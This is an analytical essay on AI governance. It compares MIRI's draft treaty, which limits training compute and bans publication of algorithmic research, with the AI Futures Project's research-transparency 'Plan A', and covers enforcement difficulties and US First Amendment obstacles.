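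### What the draft agreement would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published in November 2025 by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes a model treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations. This limit is strict, since DeepSeek used about four times as many for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need the coalition's approval and be monitored. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, into a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

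The agreement would also restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- ways to train a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or to get round the limits on training
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

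A new international body's Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into two classes. "Controlled" research could go ahead under supervision. Members would have to prevent "banned" research, and could not fund, teach, host or publish it. The division could move the boundaries as technology changed. MIRI's *Summary* explains that an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, could veto such changes. These two countries, the furthest ahead in AI, would therefore have the final word on what researchers in every member country could publish.

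Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and take confidential reports from anyone who accidentally discovered something restricted. The United States and China would check on each other by interviewing people who had worked on restricted subjects, tracking their jobs and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows, because such methods would be evidence of forbidden research.

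Scher and colleagues also want to give researchers reasons to comply. They cite an international centre that opened in 1994 to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills to other countries. AI researchers would cost much more to employ, but the principle is sensible because a ban would put many capable people out of work.

### Why a limit on computing would fail over time

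The limit on training would become less useful every year if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, matching a model that took 10^24 operations at the start would therefore take

10^24 / 3^*t* operations.

The last column of the table shows how long this would take on 16 H100s running at half their theoretical speed. Sixteen is the most that anyone could own without monitoring.

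| Years after the start | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 6 days |

A few months into the fifth year, the number falls below 10^22, so a developer would not have to report the run. After five years, someone training at the legal limit could match a model that would have taken 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start, which is more than California's threshold for a frontier model.

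Governments could lower the limits by a factor of three each year to keep up, but by the fourth year they would have to monitor anything more powerful than a fifth of an H100, which is about as powerful as a good home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

Threefold is also a low estimate of yearly algorithmic progress. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated, a run would drop below the reporting threshold in about two and a half years. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, one of the agreement's authors, cites estimates as high as sixtyfold, which would shorten this to little more than a year. Barnett also classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a published method.

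An imperfect research ban could still help. If it halved the pace of progress, so that the computing needed fell each year by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3, the reporting threshold would last more than eight years instead of four. If it cut the pace by nine-tenths, the threshold would last about 42 years. These figures assume steady progress, but a single idea can bring as much progress as several ordinary years. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate.

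### Deciding what counts as restricted

The transformer also shows how hard it would be to apply the agreement's definitions. Its inventors tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. An official reading their paper in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as work on a particular application, which the agreement would allow. Similarly, in 1940 three able physicists did not recognise that their results bore on the atomic bomb.

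An earlier draft treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a broader definition. It restricts any improvement in frontier model methods that makes the models more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts research on every approach to AI other than machine learning. The broader definition leaves officials less to argue about, but it could restrict a cheaper way for a hospital to run a model it already has. The November draft would spare more harmless work, but officials would have to decide what "significantly" and "dramatically" mean.

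Scher and colleagues answer that a permanent agency could settle such questions case by case, as an American agency already does for nuclear information that is classified from the moment it is created. But few civilian researchers need to know how to design a bomb, while a great many, including some who work on safety, use general methods for training AI. Under such a system, officials might well have restricted RLHF, even though researchers worried about AGI developed it.

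### Research that needs little computing

A ban would be easiest to enforce against large projects, because they need many people and many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to train their open models. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. The draft agreement lets people own twice that many without monitoring.

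The transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations for their experiments, 1/250 of the amount that would need approval under the agreement. They ran each experiment on one machine with less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. A good home computer could now repeat them all in roughly a week.

These figures are lower than the amount of computing actually needed, because Barnett counted only the experiments in each published paper, not failed experiments or checks that an idea still works in a large model. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about two and a half times a year. If this continues, the typical one will need about 10^24 operations by 2028, which is the agreement's limit for a single training run. One online commenter has estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing.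 That could be true even if half of all innovations take little computing to discover, since the rest may bring most of the gains.

Scher and colleagues accept that a few people with ordinary hardware could explore a completely different approach to AI unnoticed. This is a serious weakness, because the discovery they fear most is a method that needs few chips, and the people looking for one may not need many chips either. The comparison with enriching uranium in a garage is too optimistic, because enrichment requires uranium and special equipment, which the police can trace.

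A ban on publishing AI algorithms has an advantage over a ban on researching them. The authorities may never notice someone working alone, but they can see a published paper, and a discovery that stays private gives nobody else anything to build on. However, an anonymous author can post a method online in minutes, and nobody can take it back.

### Publication in other countries

If the United States alone banned publication, Chinese researchers could still publish their methods, as DeepSeek did for R1, and anyone could read them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites another DeepSeek model as evidence that developers with limited hardware can still come close to the frontier, so American controls on chip exports could not replace an agreement on research.

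Scher and colleagues agree that the ban has to be international. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They expect the United States and China to persuade most other countries to join, and to pressure the rest with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

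Even members might cheat, and a government that refuses to let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories cannot easily prove that it has no secret AI programme there. Barnett thinks such a programme would struggle to recruit top researchers unnoticed, because there are so few of them. He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were counting missiles, which are much easier to find than a few mathematicians working on an algorithm.

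### Models that do the research themselves

A ban on publication slows a field by keeping people from learning what others have found. If an AI model can find the same method by itself, its owner does not need the paper. Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI can automate research.

The draft agreement would let people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, these did not clearly seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption now looks doubtful for the best models. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there, and AI models have helped find weaknesses in widely used ciphers. Neither finding shows that a model could rediscover a secret training method on a small, unmonitored computer, but a government can no longer assume that the ban needs to restrain only human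 researchers.

Inspectors could monitor how people use the most capable models, as companies already do to catch users who want help with biological weapons. That works only if inspectors know where all the copies are. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. Barnett says nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone. He therefore wants governments to act before companies train models that can automate AI research. Companies may already have trained such models, but a ban could still keep newer methods from the people who run today's models.

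### Lost benefits and the power to censor

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, calls the book's proposals "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer argues that a complete ban on AI research would give up large benefits to health and productivity, and that international bodies with the power to use force would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. The reviewer also doubts that there is a danger to prevent, arguing that language models only predict text and cannot act in the world. The claim that they cannot act is out of date, since companies now have models carry out much of their research.

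The criticism about lost benefits applies less to the November draft, under which people could keep using existing models and developing medical tools. But better general models would probably help doctors and scientists too, and the agreement might delay those models for decades. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the delay. The same reasoning would count against the ban for someone who thinks the chance is tiny.

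Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers. To limit such abuse, they suggest giving several countries joint control, keeping the restrictions narrow and making the system transparent. But they mainly respond that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they think perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight.

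Bans would be hard to administer transparently, because an official cannot fully explain why a paper was banned without describing its method. The public therefore could not tell whether the paper was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Nuclear secrecy similarly made a whole subject feel off limits to ordinary citizens. The penalties could also frighten people away from lawful work close to what is banned. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

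### Obstacles in American law

In the United States, such a ban would have to overcome the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A court order or licensing system that stops publication in advance is called a *prior restraint*, and the Supreme Court presumes prior restraints unconstitutional. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, was not convinced that printing them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A paper on a better training method would rarely meet that test, because someone else would have to use the method before it did any harm.

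The closest court cases do not settle whether such a ban would be legal. The 1979 injunction against *The Progressive* rested on a law about nuclear weapons, and no higher court ruled on it. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over his encryption program supports a right to publish, but it also left no binding precedent.

Congress could instead punish authors after they publish. Such a law would usually not be a prior restraint, but it would still restrict speech because of its content. The government would therefore normally have to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing human extinction is a compelling interest, but the government would have more trouble proving that a particular kind of algorithm risked causing extinction. A vague definition of the banned algorithms would also make the law easier to strike down. A treaty would not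 remove these limits, because treaties cannot override the Constitution.

Scher and colleagues list some existing American powers that might help, but each has a large gap. The government can order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, but AI researchers can publish an algorithm without applying for a patent. Export law can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it, but it generally exempts published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share. NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that complicated the plan to redact the H5N1 papers, leaves federally funded fundamental research open unless the government classifies it. A president could replace the directive without asking Congress, but the First Amendment would still apply.

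The government has more freedom to regulate what people do than what they publish, so a limit on the size of training runs would face fewer legal obstacles than a ban on publishing algorithms.

Congress has been focusing on AI companies. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the provisions on frontier models are the most important ones for many AI developers. On 23 July, the two representatives introduced those provisions as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (*Congress moves at tech pace*, 2026). These are ways to get more information from AI companies, which is very different from banning the publication of algorithms.

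### A plan to publish nearly everything

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has proposed almost the opposite of a publication ban. In *AI 2040*, a scenario it released in July 2026, the United States and China slow AI down together, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

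Under Plan A, the public could see nearly all the algorithms, code and experiments of the leading developers almost immediately. Only the weights, some of the data and a few other details would stay secret. A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, compares this approach with three alternatives.

| Policy | Who sees new algorithms | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
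| Total research transparency | Almost everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside secure sites; others read redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send anything out | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale research | Nobody, because there are none | None given |

The group calls these percentages very rough and says its members are not security experts. The third policy is so strict because a researcher can often memorise an algorithm and walk out with it.

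To protect the weights, research centres would send out only about one megabyte of data a second, and anyone could read a copy of that data. The group describes this limit as a layer of defence. It would not be enough by itself, because a thief using the whole connection could send out a terabyte of weights in less than twelve days.

The main argument for Plan A is that governments will regulate AI badly if the only experts who know the latest facts work for the regulated companies. If everyone can see the evidence, rival companies and academics can point out mistakes, and far more people can work on safety. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy a discovery immediately. Under Plan A, governments would also directly limit how fast algorithms improve, so it shares some aims with MIRI's agreement.

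In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR employee describes the restrictions evaluators now face. For a recent report on several companies, METR had to justify in advance each piece of information it wanted to publish, and could not ask open-ended questions such as how a company trains its models. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints. In one exercise, only one METR employee had access to the information, and he spent three weeks hiding his reactions from his manager. The author would welcome total transparency but doubts it will happen, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

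Plan A could also discourage some safety research, because a company could not hide tests that made its models look bad. The plan's greatest danger is that secret projects could use the published algorithms. The AI Futures Project accepts that risk because it worries more about bad regulation.

A critic on LessWrong thought Plan A would do too little to stop researchers from publishing an algorithm so efficient that people could build a superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted researchers to hold security clearances and face criminal penalties for sharing advanced methods, and wanted the United States and China to place officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know these methods and could each use them secretly. The critic agreed that the proposal would probably still end in disaster, but thought any delay was worth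 having.

Which plan is safer depends largely on how much computing power the next breakthrough takes. If it takes a large data centre, inspectors can watch for it, and publishing the details does little to help anyone without one. If a few people with ordinary computers can find it, MIRI's ban might not stop them, but Plan A would let them publish it.
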